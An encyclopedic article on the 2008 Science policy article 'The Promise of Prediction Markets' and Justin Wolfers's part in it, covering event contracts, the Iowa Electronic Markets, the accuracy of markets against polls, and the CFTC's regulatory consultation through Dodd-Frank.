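# Justin Wolfers and "The Promise of Prediction Markets" (Science, 2008)

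## Prediction markets and US law before 2008

*The Promise of Prediction Markets*, by Kenneth Arrow, Robert Forsythe and colleagues, is a two-page policy article published in *Science* on 16 May 2008. Its 22 authors, most of them economists, asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and related markets, to permit small, not-for-profit markets in which people trade on uncertain events such as elections. Justin Wolfers, one of the 22, was then at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and is now at the University of Michigan. He had also worked for professional bookmakers in his native Australia, according to Morrow's June 2026 CNN article, *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets*.

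### How an event contract works

A prediction market is a market in contracts whose payment depends on an uncertain future event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) calls these event contracts. The example contract in the 2008 article pays $1 if Candidate X wins the presidential election and nothing otherwise. A price of 53 cents is usually taken to mean that traders collectively give X a 53% chance of winning.

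If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 53 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 7 cents by buying it, and one who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 8 cents by selling it. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody still willing to risk money expects to profit by moving it further. Economists dispute how closely the resulting price matches a probability, but a trader who knows something the others do not can make money by trading on it, which moves the price.

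Candidate X's contract is winner-take-all. A vote-share contract instead pays in proportion to the vote. In an example from the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008), a candidate takes 40% of the votes cast for the two major parties' candidates, so the contract pays 40 cents. The same price means different things on the two types of contract. A price of 53 cents on a vote-share contract is a forecast that the candidate will take 53% of the vote, and a candidate with that much support on the eve of an election usually has much more than a 53% chance of winning.

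The best-known vote-share contracts came from the University of Iowa, which sold them in $1 sets containing one contract for each candidate. Since the vote shares add up to 100%, a set pays out $1 whoever wins, and the exchange risks no money of its own. Scientific American's *When Markets Beat the Polls* (2008) describes an imaginary trade in the 2004 race between George W. Bush and John Kerry. Joe bought a set for $1. He believed that Kerry would take 60% of the vote, so he sold the Bush contract for 50 cents and used the money to buy a second Kerry contract. The two Kerry contracts would have paid $1.20 if Joe had been right, but Kerry took about 49%, so Joe got back 98 cents.

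### The Iowa market and its letters

In late March 1988, three economists at the University of Iowa, George Neumann, Robert Forsythe and Forrest Nelson, complained over beers in Iowa City that the polls had not predicted Jesse Jackson's victory in the Michigan Democratic caucuses. All three later co-authored the 2008 article. They wondered whether a market would do better. A market would also let them test the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that a price reflects all available information about the thing traded.

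The dean of the business college was enthusiastic, but Neumann told Scientific American that the dean of arts and sciences, a political scientist, thought it "the stupidest thing he had ever heard of". The university's general counsel resisted using real money until the state attorney general allowed the market under an Iowa law that permits office betting pools. The Iowa Political Stock Market opened on 1 June 1988. Nearly 200 students and faculty members, each limited to investing $500, traded contracts worth $8,123 in total. On election day the closing prices were closer to the result than six major polls were.

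The attorney general's assurance applied only in Iowa. For the 1992 presidential election, the organizers planned to admit traders nationwide and expected about 20 universities to join. They recognized that their contracts resembled futures more than stocks, which could bring them under the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that gives the CFTC its powers. The file later released as the CFTC's *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (2005) begins with Neumann's inquiry of 5 December 1991. The staff answered on 5 February 1992 with a no-action letter, a written statement that they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient meets stated conditions.

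The conditions came largely from Neumann's own description of the project. The CFTC staff relied on the market having fewer than 1,000 traders, mainly students and faculty, who could each invest at most $500. Four professors would run it without pay, charge no commission and not advertise.

A second letter, dated 18 June 1993, replaced these terms with somewhat wider ones, which still applied in 2008, by which time the market had been renamed the Iowa Electronic Markets. The letter covered contracts on elections, economic indicators and certain exchange rates. A participant could risk $500 in any one submarket (the contracts on a particular election, say), and the university had to cap each submarket at between 1,000 and 2,000 traders. The relief still rested on the market's academic purpose and the university's promise to take no profit. Most traders stayed far below the $500 limit. In August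 1995, *Iowa Market Takes Stock of Presidential Candidates* (Angrist, 1995) reported 3,700 open accounts holding about $54,000, an average of less than $15 each.

The letters gave little formal protection. The 1992 letter stated the position of one division's staff and did not bind the Commission, and its signatory declined to give any opinion on state law. The 1993 letter left open whether the CFTC had jurisdiction over the market. But the letters were more useful in practice than their wording suggested. Neumann told the law professor Tom Bell that several states had threatened to sue and that the CFTC's letters had been "our trump card", according to Bell's *Do Gambling Laws Threaten Prediction Markets?*. When Iowa opened a market on Hillary Clinton's Senate race, a New York district attorney wrote to demand the name of every New York resident trading in it. Neumann pointed to the no-action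 letter and invited the prosecutor to file suit.

### Gambling law and everyone else

As of May 2008 no other prediction market had obtained such a letter. Other operators had to consider state gambling laws, under which a contract on an election can look like a bet. In *A new approach for regulating information markets* ("information markets" are prediction markets), the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2006) counted six states that had prohibited internet gambling, including Texas, Illinois and Nevada. In 2008 the count in *Science* was eight. Older gambling statutes could apply in other states, and Utah outlawed all gambling. A website has customers in every state, so restrictive laws in one state were enough to cause trouble.

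Federal law added to the uncertainty. The Wire Act of 1961 makes it a crime for anyone in the betting business to use "wire communications" to take bets across state lines. Hahn and Tetlock found it unclear whether that phrase includes the internet and whether the Act covers bets on anything besides sports. The Justice Department had nonetheless brought Wire Act charges against at least 20 internet gambling operators, all of whom operated offshore and said they had licenses from foreign governments. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 forbids gambling businesses to accept card payments or bank transfers for unlawful online bets, but leaves existing federal and state law to determine which bets are unlawful. Operators unsure whether event contracts counted as gambling therefore also had to worry about whether they could legally accept these payments.

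Businesses found ways around these restrictions, each with drawbacks. HedgeStreet put itself under CFTC regulation in 2004 and listed contracts that paid $10 or nothing on things like gasoline prices. Goldman Sachs held auctions on economic statistics under an exemption for privately negotiated trades. TradeSports, which offered contracts on politics and sports, operated from abroad, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange used play money. A university that wanted to study elections with real money could not easily copy any of them. Tetlock and Hahn (2007) pointed out in *When Gambling Is Good* that rules written for high-volume commercial futures markets are expensive to follow, and that a regulated exchange could list only contracts with a clear economic function. That was why no for-profit US exchange offered contracts on elections.

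### The Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market

Prediction markets also carried a political risk, as two of the later *Science* authors had learned firsthand. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began to fund work on prediction markets. One of its contractors was Net Exchange, a firm founded by the economist John Ledyard, which brought in Robin Hanson of George Mason University. Hanson describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries for each quarter. They could also trade on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighboring countries. The design required the organizers to subsidize the traders, and they had set aside $50,000 for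 this, so they limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

On 28 July 2003, four days before registration was due to open, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project as a market in terror. The Defense Department cancelled it the next day. The deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told a Senate hearing, "I share your shock at this kind of program", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*. Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong to say people could have bet on individual attacks, and that nobody in Congress asked the team whether it was true. But the plan included a forecast of Western casualties from terrorism, and a sample screen on the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible contracts.

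Wolfers defended the project in the *Washington Post* on 31 July with Eric Zitzewitz, an economist then at Stanford who later also co-wrote the *Science* paper. Dorgan (2003), in *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market*, answered a week later that terrorists could trade to make money or to mislead, that markets had been badly wrong about Enron and the dot-com companies, and that it was "morally bankrupt" to make a game of soldiers' deaths. The low stakes reasonably answered the worry about profit, since winning $30 would not motivate an attack, but they did not address the moral complaint. The field lost its government sponsor but kept private interest. Hahn and Tetlock described the episode as bad publicity and noted that the markets had continued to grow.

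### The research case in 2004

The following spring, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) published *Prediction Markets*, the survey that economists and the CFTC itself would cite. It begins with the Pentagon project and a related TradeSports contract, which paid $100 if John Poindexter, whose DARPA office housed the project, was out by the end of August 2003. Early prices implied a 40% chance. On 31 July, within minutes of the first reports that Poindexter would go, the price jumped to around $80. It fell back toward $50 as August passed without a departure, then closed at $96 on the day the resignation letter appeared.

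Much of the survey explains what different contracts can reveal. The price of a winner-take-all contract estimates a probability, and the price of a vote-share contract (an "index contract" in the survey) estimates an average. In a spread contract, the bet pays even money and traders bid on the cutoff, such as the vote share a candidate must exceed. The cutoff settles at the median, where traders think either outcome is equally likely. Prices can also show how unsure traders are. If one contract pays the outcome *y* and another pays *y*², their prices give the expected values E[*y*] and E[*y*²], and the standard deviation of the forecast is the square root of E[*y*²] − (E[*y*])².

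The evidence for prediction markets' accuracy was good in comparisons with crude forecasts but much less impressive in comparisons with expert ones. It came from the Iowa election markets and a few other cases. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conceded that beating a mechanical reading of the polls is not a very demanding test of an election market. An internal market at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's own process did. At Siemens, employees trading on a software project predicted that it would miss its deadline when the planning tools still showed that it could be met. Prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange tracked the opening-weekend takings of 489 films. The toughest comparison was between the Goldman Sachs auctions on economic statistics and the average forecast of about 50 professionals. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found no meaningful difference between the two, but they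 had only 11 to 16 releases for each statistic.

The corporate markets mattered most for the later proposal because they were so small. Those at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens had between 20 and 60 traders, and the firms had to subsidize trading, but the forecasts were still good. If that held generally, markets could be useful without large stakes or many traders. The survey expressed more caution about using markets to choose between policies. Traders may expect a weak economy if a certain candidate wins, for instance, without thinking the candidate would cause it.

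### The 2007 Statement

The legal half of the proposal came from Hahn and Tetlock. Hahn ran a joint center on regulation for two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and Brookings, and Tetlock was then at the University of Texas. They released a first version of their paper, *A New Approach for Regulating Information Markets*, through the center (Hahn and Tetlock 2004). In the version published in 2006, they thank Wolfers and Zitzewitz for comments and include the 53-cent example, with Bush as the candidate. They accepted that there are good reasons to regulate gambling, such as addiction, fraud and the ease with which young people can bet online, but argued that many prediction markets serve an economic purpose and should not fall under the same rules.

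They therefore wanted to move authority over many of these markets from the states to the CFTC, with federal law preempting (overriding) state law. The CFTC would apply an "economic purpose test". A contract would pass if it was likely to offer significant opportunities for hedging (offsetting a loss one would otherwise bear) or to yield valuable information for economic decisions.

In May 2007 the AEI-Brookings center published a shorter and more cautious request, *Statement on Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Sunder and colleagues, 2007). It asked regulators for a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which an activity counts as lawful, for certain small-stakes markets. Tetlock and Hahn described the plan in a newspaper on 11 May. The safe harbor would cover not-for-profit markets, with an investment limit of perhaps $2,000 per participant, and the CFTC could create it by no-action letter or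 formal guidelines. Tetlock and Hahn wanted Congress to pay for the CFTC's work and to consider preempting state gambling law, which was central to the earlier paper, only later, if the benefits proved as large as they expected.

The Statement's 25 signatories included four Nobel laureates in economics (Arrow, Daniel Kahneman, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith), the three founders of the Iowa market, Hanson and Ledyard from the Pentagon project, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz. Twenty-two of the signatories, all but Kahneman, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, co-authored the *Science* article a year later.

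## What the 2008 article argued and proposed

Arrow and colleagues started from the idea that no one knows everything that bears on an election or a product launch, but many people each know a little. A market can collect what they know, because almost anyone can trade and traders with better information earn a profit. Friedrich Hayek had made the same argument about prices in general in 1945. The 22 authors thought the possible uses were "virtually limitless", from guiding a company's investments to guiding a government's monetary policy. They listed ten large corporations that had already tried prediction markets, including Google and Microsoft.

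### The evidence

"The Promise of Prediction Markets" gave three examples of forecasts that market prices could improve: election polls, a company's forecasts of printer sales, and the National Weather Service's forecasts. It included a figure and a source only for the election example.

The figure plots the average error of Iowa's vote-share prices against the days remaining before the presidential elections of 1988, 1992, 1996 and 2000. In the final week, the prices missed the two-party vote by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup polls. At 150 days, the market's average error was 5 points. "The Promise of Prediction Markets" calls this impressive because polls taken that early are much less accurate as predictions.

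Four elections are a very small sample, and the 2008 article left out 2004 even though the result was already available. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had included it in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (2006), where the average error over 13 candidacies from 1988 to 2004 was 1.6 points for the market and 1.9 for Gallup. The market's lead there was only half as large as in the 2008 article, though the two comparisons don't match exactly because the 2006 figures include third-party candidates.

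The printer example comes from a joint project that Hewlett-Packard and the California Institute of Technology began in 1996. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, describe twelve forecasts over three years, most of them of a product's monthly sales. The organizers divided the possible sales figures into about ten ranges and opened a market for each, with a contract that paid $1 if sales fell in that range. They recruited employees from different parts of the business as traders because each was likely to know something different. The traders started with some cash and contracts, and traded at lunchtime and in the evening for a week.

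Hahn and Tetlock report that the markets beat the company's official forecasts 15 times out of 16, though Chen and Plott describe fewer forecasts. Chen and Plott also had anecdotal evidence that the official forecasters sometimes used the market's prices, so the two sets of forecasts may not have been independent.

The weather example probably refers to Roll's 1984 paper *Orange Juice and Weather*. More than 98% of US frozen concentrated orange juice came from the region around Orlando, so a freeze there could affect the national price. According to a teaching text from the Economics Network, Roll found that returns on orange juice futures were statistically significantly related to later errors in the official temperature forecasts for central Florida. The futures price apparently contained information that the official forecast lacked. But orange juice futures trade in an ordinary commercial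 market, where traders have crops and inventories to protect, so they are weak evidence for what a small research exchange could do.

### Markets against polls

The election example comes from *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008). Berg, Nelson and Rietz, all directors of the Iowa market, collected 964 national polls from the five elections between 1988 and 2004. They compared each poll with the Iowa vote-share price at midnight on the poll's last day, before traders could have seen its results. The price was closer to the eventual vote 74% of the time, with an average error of 1.82 points against 3.37 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average error was 2.65 points for the market and 4.49 for the polls.

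The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted these results but thought the test unfair, because a poll measures how people would vote today, whereas a price forecasts how they will vote on election day. Early leads usually shrink, and a forecast based on a poll should allow for that.

To do so, Erikson and Wlezien used polls going back to 1952. For each of the 200 days before an election, they estimated V = α + βP, where P is the incumbent party's share in the polls minus 50 and V is its share of the actual vote minus 50. The slope β is a little under 0.4 at 200 days and rises to about 0.8 by election day. If β is 0.4 and α is zero, a 60–40 poll lead becomes a forecast of 54–46. For each election they used only data from earlier ones, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. The table gives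 the average errors in percentage points.

| Election | Latest poll, unadjusted | Iowa price | Latest poll, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 5.55 | 3.93 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 7.06 | 5.68 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 5.32 | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| All | 4.46 | 2.41 | 2.13 |

The adjusted polls were more accurate than the market overall because of 1988 and 1992, when the market was new. The market was more accurate in 1996 and 2000, and the two were nearly tied in 2004. Averaging the adjusted polls over a week reduced their error to 1.7 points and made them more accurate than the market in every election except 2000.

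Winner-take-all prices did much worse. Erikson and Wlezien converted the polls into probabilities of victory and found that these probabilities were closer to the outcome than the Iowa price on 87% of days across four elections. Traders were overestimating the chances of long shots, and early in a campaign the price stayed near 50 cents even when the polls clearly favored one candidate.

Berg and colleagues knew of this work and gave three reasons for using unadjusted polls. They wanted results that would apply where no long history of polling exists, forecasters did not agree on the best adjustment, and the media report unadjusted polls and the public relies on them. The first reason supports the *Science* article's wider case, because a company with a new product doesn't have fifty years of polls to learn from. But it doesn't support the claim about presidential elections, where that history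 exists.

Wolfers had already answered Erikson in January 2008, in an exchange that the statistician Gelman (2008) posted online. He thought four elections were too few to show whether markets or corrected polls forecast better, and called the two "pretty darn close". He argued that markets were still useful to anyone without the time to adjust polls as carefully as Erikson and Wlezien had. Erikson replied that he had looked for evidence that prices contain information missing from the polls and had found none. Wolfers agreed that markets mostly follow polls, but said betting markets had also done well before scientific polling existed. He also accepted that enthusiasts often overstate the evidence, and reported a "very strong" bias toward long shots in political markets.

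The two had a friendly bet on whether Erikson's results would hold up in a larger sample, and planned to test this together on about 100 state-level markets from 2004 and 2008. Wolfers predicted that even uncorrected prices would beat adjusted polls. When David Rothschild compared the two methods on races from 2008, uncorrected prices were slightly less accurate than adjusted polls, while prices corrected for bias were more accurate.

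Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, later ran a test closer to the *Science* article's claim that prices can improve a forecast based on polls. They assembled election-eve betting prices from 30 presidential elections since 1880. Before 1936, when there were no polls, the logarithm of the betting odds had a correlation of 0.96 with the vote. From 1936 to 2008 the correlation was 0.65, and once they took the final week's polls into account, the prices added nothing to the forecast. This is evidence against the claim, but it applies only to the eve of an election and comes from only 16 elections with both polls and prices.

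### What a price measures

"The Promise of Prediction Markets" interprets a price of 53 cents as a 53% chance and covers the "lively debate" about biases in one sentence with five references. One of them is to the economist Charles Manski, who questioned whether a price is a probability. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), he complained that the Iowa economists had relied on Hayek's broad argument without showing how traders' beliefs produce a price, and he built a simple model to find out.

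Suppose all traders have the same budget and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected profit. (Manski's result also holds with unequal budgets, provided they are unrelated to beliefs.) The contract costs *p*, and an opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen, costs 1 − *p*. Traders who put the chance of the event above *p* spend their whole budget on the contract, and those who put it below *p* spend theirs on the opposite one.

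Let *s* be the share of traders who buy the contract. With $1 each, they can afford 1/*p* contracts apiece, while the other traders can afford 1/(1 − *p*) of the opposite kind. The exchange issues the two contracts in pairs, so the totals must be equal:

*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)

This gives *s* = *p*, so the price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. At 53 cents, 53% of traders think the chance is above 53%, but the price does not show how far above.

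The average belief could therefore be very different from the price. It is highest if the buyers, a share *p* of all traders, are certain that the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below *p*. The average then approaches *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *p*, or 2*p* − *p*². It is lowest if the buyers put the chance just above *p* and everyone else thinks the event is impossible. The average then approaches *p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *p*². At a price of 53 cents, the average belief can be between 28% and 78%. The range is narrower for prices near zero or one, with a range of about 90% to nearly 100% at 95 cents.

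Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people would bet everything they have on a small advantage. They assumed instead that traders have log utility, meaning that the value they place on wealth rises with its logarithm. Such a trader feels the loss of half their money as strongly as the gain from doubling it, and so bets cautiously. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximizes

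*q* log(*y* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *q*) log(*y* − *xp*)

and the answer is *x* = *y*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where a negative number means selling. At a price of 53 cents, someone with $100 and a belief of 60% buys about 28 contracts for $15. Manski's trader would spend the full $100.

Purchases and sales must cancel out across the market, so the sum of *y*(*q* − *p*) over all traders is zero. Solving for the price gives *p* = Σ*yq*/Σ*y*, which is the average belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the average belief.

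This exact match requires log utility, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that other cautious attitudes to risk came close. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, price and average belief usually differed by less than a percentage point. On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. From these figures, they estimated an average belief between 54% and 59% under a variety of assumptions about risk and the spread of beliefs. They called Manski's model a "worst-case scenario". Manski acknowledged the log-utility result but maintained that a price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together, and that interpreting a price is "a subtle matter".

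Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument was stronger for ordinary markets, but Manski's assumptions are more realistic when stakes are small, because people have little reason to be cautious with sums they can easily afford to lose. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treated traders as risk-neutral in their 2004 survey for this reason. Their reply to Manski listed constraints on trading among the things that could make prices less reliable. A deposit cap is such a constraint, although most Iowa traders never came near theirs. Neither model addresses whether the average belief is correct.

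### The proposed safe harbor

Arrow and colleagues wanted the CFTC to create a safe harbor for three kinds of operator. Nonprofit research institutions, such as universities and think tanks, could run exchanges like Iowa's. Government agencies could do the same for similar research. Other businesses and nonprofits could run markets only for their own employees and contractors. A company running a public exchange for profit would not qualify.

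The cap would have limited each person's total deposits at an exchange to "perhaps something like $2000 per year". The authors admitted that any definition of small stakes is somewhat arbitrary. Their limit was higher than Iowa's $500 in each submarket, and the proposal would not have stopped someone from using several exchanges.

An exchange could charge modest fees to recover its administrative and regulatory costs but not make a profit. The proposal would bar brokers and paid advisers, so nobody could earn a commission by selling contracts to vulnerable customers. The exchanges would regulate themselves, making reasonable efforts to prevent fraud and manipulation, and would have to tell customers about the risks. Within these limits, researchers could experiment with fees, rules against manipulation and ways of attracting enough trading.

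The article proposed that the CFTC allow contracts on "any economically meaningful event". Arrow and colleagues did not define the phrase, but they wrote that political events, environmental risks and economic indicators would count and that sports results "presumably" would not. The hardest decision, how to distinguish useful markets from gambling, was left largely to the regulator. The proposal would also presumably exclude sports betting, which Wolfers, a co-author, named when Erikson asked him for the best case for prediction markets outside elections.

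The safe harbor could be a set of no-action letters like Iowa's, but the authors doubted these would give enough protection and urged the CFTC to consider formal rules or guidance approved by the Commission itself. They asked Congress to pay for the CFTC's extra work and to look for another legal framework if the agency's existing powers proved inadequate.

They also asked Congress to specify that a no-action letter, or something similar, preempts overlapping state and federal gambling laws. This was the article's most far-reaching request, because a staff letter that did not bind the Commission could have overridden a state's criminal law. A year earlier, Tetlock and Hahn had been willing to leave preemption for later.

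The authors conceded that people could not hedge much risk with $2,000, but said the small exchanges could serve as "proofs of concept" for later, larger markets under different rules.

### Wolfers's part in the article

The byline is alphabetical, so Wolfers's place as second-to-last author does not show how much he contributed. Hahn was the corresponding author, and his center at the American Enterprise Institute supported the work, which suggests that he organized it. The article does not state who wrote what.

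Wolfers's research supplied much of the article's evidence, whoever drafted the text. Four of the 20 notes cite papers he co-wrote with Zitzewitz. The 2004 survey is the source of the figure and the Gallup comparison, and the reply to Manski is among the references on bias. A paper on Google's internal markets supports the list of companies, and a 2007 paper, also co-written with Erik Snowberg, supports the claim that markets could improve decisions.

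The article lists 22 authors, but some accounts say 19, perhaps because the byline has only 19 numbered affiliations. Robin Hanson made this mistake on the day of publication in a blog post, *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*, which mentions "eighteen coauthors". He added that his endorsement meant only that he expected the proposed change to improve on the status quo. Wolfers may also have had reservations, since he had been more cautious about the evidence in January than the article was in May.

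## The CFTC's consultation and the years of small markets, 2008 to 2022

On 1 May 2008, 15 days before the *Science* article appeared, the CFTC issued a concept release on prediction markets. A concept release is a request for public comment that an agency can make before it proposes any rule. Hanson called the timing a coincidence in *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*, but the agency knew the economists' work. The release's first footnote cites four publications on prediction markets, including the 2004 survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, and all six people who wrote them also co-wrote the *Science* article.

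Since 2005, CFTC staff had received many requests for guidance on event contracts covering subjects from presidential elections to the length of celebrity marriages. In a press release, the CFTC's acting chairman, Walt Lukken, asked what distinguishes these markets "from pure gambling outside the CFTC's jurisdiction" (CFTC, 2008).

### What the CFTC asked

The CFTC asked 24 detailed questions about whether event contracts fell within its jurisdiction, whether it should exempt any that did, how to treat contracts that resembled gambling, and how to address the possible preemption of state gambling laws.

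Jurisdiction was difficult to determine because the Commodity Exchange Act defines a commodity so broadly. The Act names wheat, cotton and other goods, but it also covers events that traders cannot control and that have a financial, commercial or economic consequence. Since 1992, regulated exchanges had listed contracts on measures such as insured property losses, bankruptcies and temperatures, which CFTC staff thought had predictable economic effects. The CFTC put a presidential candidate's share of the vote in a different category, along with the hours Americans spend in traffic.

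The agency was considering three ways to permit event contracts: staff no-action letters like Iowa's, a policy statement, or an exemption under section 4(c) of the Act. Section 4(c) allows the Commission to exempt a whole class of transactions if it finds that the exemption would serve the public interest. The Commission does not first have to decide whether the Act applies to the transactions.

Another advantage of a section 4(c) exemption was that the Act already preempted state gambling law for exempted trades, as it did for trades on regulated exchanges. The release mentions no such protection for trades covered only by a staff no-action letter. Arrow and colleagues wanted Congress to give those letters the same power.

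The exemption covered only trading between "appropriate persons", a category meant mainly for institutions and wealthy traders. *The CFTC safe-harbor option for event markets*, a post on the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle, pointed out that the Commission could add other people if suitable protections applied to them, and argued that the low stakes and fees in the economists' proposal might be protection enough.

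The CFTC also asked whether academic markets, companies' internal markets and markets in very low-value contracts should face lighter rules than designated contract markets, the registered exchanges open to the general public. This was close to what the economists wanted, and the CFTC could apparently do most of it without new legislation.

### Who answered

The CFTC's *Comment File for Federal Register Release 73 FR 25669* (2008) lists 31 numbered comments. Vernon Smith's arrived first, on 2 May. Four more of the article's 22 co-authors commented: Hanson sent two comments, Robert Litan signed a joint letter, and Forrest Nelson and George Neumann wrote with the other directors of the Iowa market. Neither Wolfers nor Hahn, the article's corresponding author, is listed. The futures exchange operator CME Group, HedgeStreet, a group of stock and options exchanges, and the Securities and Exchange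 Commission also commented, as did Microsoft in April 2009.

Intrade, a commercial exchange based in Ireland, quoted Wolfers in its comment to the CFTC as saying that it ran "the most interesting markets around". Its chief executive, John Delaney, objected to a safe harbor for academic markets only. According to his letter, reproduced in Midas Oracle's *What InTrade CEO John Delaney told the CFTC about event markets*, Intrade had listed more than 211,000 markets and had given its data to many of the academics, usually for free. Delaney found it strange that they would exclude Intrade, and suggested that they had settled for what seemed politically achievable. He had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the research did rely heavily on commercial exchanges. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, for example, had used TradeSports prices in their survey.

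The law professor Tom Bell wrote the joint letter that Litan signed, which had 19 signatories. Giberson published the full text in *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*. Bell and the others asked the CFTC above all to avoid harming markets that already worked. They wanted it to offer Iowa's no-action status to other academic and experimental markets that charged no commission, including those run by tax-paying companies. They called Iowa's $500 limit "meager" and thought that even $5,000 would be too little for serious hedging. If the CFTC wrote detailed rules, they wanted clear limits on its jurisdiction, so that a market could escape burdensome rules by changing its business model. Litan was therefore supporting a looser plan than the one he had co-written in *Science*.

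Hanson went further in questioning the article's conditions. In his comment of 7 July, which Midas Oracle reproduced, he called it "mostly wishful thinking" to expect nonprofits to run more informative markets than businesses. He also thought a limit on stakes would keep out large hedging markets but do little to keep out ordinary gambling.

Hanson's main concern was the cost of regulation. He had heard that approval for a conventional futures market cost about $1 million, which he considered reasonable for a market where people hedge large risks. But a forecast on a minor topic might be worth only $1,000 to society, so nobody would create the market if compliance cost more than a few hundred dollars. Forecasts on a million such topics would be worth $1 billion. He thought small stakes would be enough to motivate traders, because traders in laboratory experiments put in real effort for a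 few tens of dollars.

Hanson proposed separating useful markets from gambling by looking at who pays. A gambling business makes money from its customers. If a sponsor instead covers the fees and subsidizes trading, so that traders do not lose money on average, the sponsor presumably values the forecast. Hanson wanted the CFTC to permit at least these markets. He acknowledged that some forecasts valuable to the public would find no sponsor, and that a sponsor might value a forecast more than society does.

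The CFA Institute Centre for Financial Market Integrity, part of a professional association for investment analysts, was more cautious. In December 2008, during the financial crisis, it asked the CFTC to keep event contracts off regulated exchanges. It thought CFTC recognition could lead small investors to believe the contracts were safe, and that policing the unclear line between finance and gambling would use up the agency's resources. In its survey of nearly 1,100 members, 65% thought event contracts provided valuable information, but only 14% considered them suitable for customers' investment accounts. The Centre supported continued trading in private venues and did not want the contracts banned.

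### Objections from supporters of prediction markets

Some of the proposal's strongest critics wanted more prediction markets. Steven Levitt, the University of Chicago economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, had declined to sign the 2007 Statement. According to Techdirt's *Steven Levitt On The Move To Legalize Prediction Markets* (2007), he was generally reluctant to sign public letters and thought this one did not go far enough. He saw no reason to treat prediction markets differently from other forms of gambling.

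Chris Hibbert, who later signed Bell's letter, made a more practical objection in *Safe Harbor Letter too Timid*, a 2007 post on Midas Oracle. He thought markets on dry subjects needed entertaining ones alongside them, such as contracts on the Oscars, to keep traders coming back. A rule that allowed only economically meaningful contracts could exclude the entertaining ones. Hibbert understood why the economists had left out sports, but he feared they had limited their aims "just enough to prevent any big wins".

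Others objected to the ban on profit. In a comment on Midas Oracle's *Economists Petition on Prediction Markets*, Alex Forshaw argued that without the prospect of a large return, nobody would pay for the technology, customer support and advertising needed to attract traders. A market with few traders would have little liquidity, so even a modest trade could move the price. In the comments on another post, *Bob Hahn turns the PETITION into a CONSENSUS*, Michael Giberson suspected the academics of self-interest, since they gave up little by excluding commercial exchanges that would compete with their own. Jason Ruspini replied that traders could make a profit even if the exchange could not.

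The deposit cap limited that profit. A trader who puts the chance of an event at 60% expects to gain 7 cents on each 53-cent contract. With $2,000, the trader can buy about 3,774 contracts, for an expected gain of about $264. Under Iowa's $500 limit, the expected gain is about $66. Even a trader who is certain of the outcome can make only about $1,774 on the $2,000.

These sums would not pay for an opinion poll or several weeks of research, but they could be enough to get people to reveal what they already knew, such as a salesperson's estimate of next month's orders. The small corporate markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens worked this way. The liquidity objection was therefore more serious for public markets that depend on costly research than for markets inside a company.

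A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought that the cap and the restrictions on operators and topics would make coverage too patchy to test what prediction markets could do. Hanson himself had endorsed the proposal only as an improvement on the status quo. After filing his comment with the CFTC, he wrote that he would legalize gambling in general "if I were king", but that the agency needed help with a public and a Congress wary of legalizing gambling.

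### Dodd-Frank and the Nadex contracts

The consultation produced no rule. Ozimek (2014), in *The Regulation and Value of Prediction Markets*, found that the CFTC never gave a comprehensive response to the comments. The agency answered part of the jurisdiction question in 2010, when it approved two markets for futures on film box-office revenue. It noted that exchanges had already submitted more than 500 contracts based on some kind of event. It also said that a contract on an event could still be a contract on a commodity, and accepted that film companies could use the box-office contracts to hedge.

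Congress reversed the box-office decision within months. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, excluded box-office revenue from the definition of a commodity, which in effect banned the futures. The Act also let the CFTC prohibit event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The Commission can add similar activities to this list by rule.

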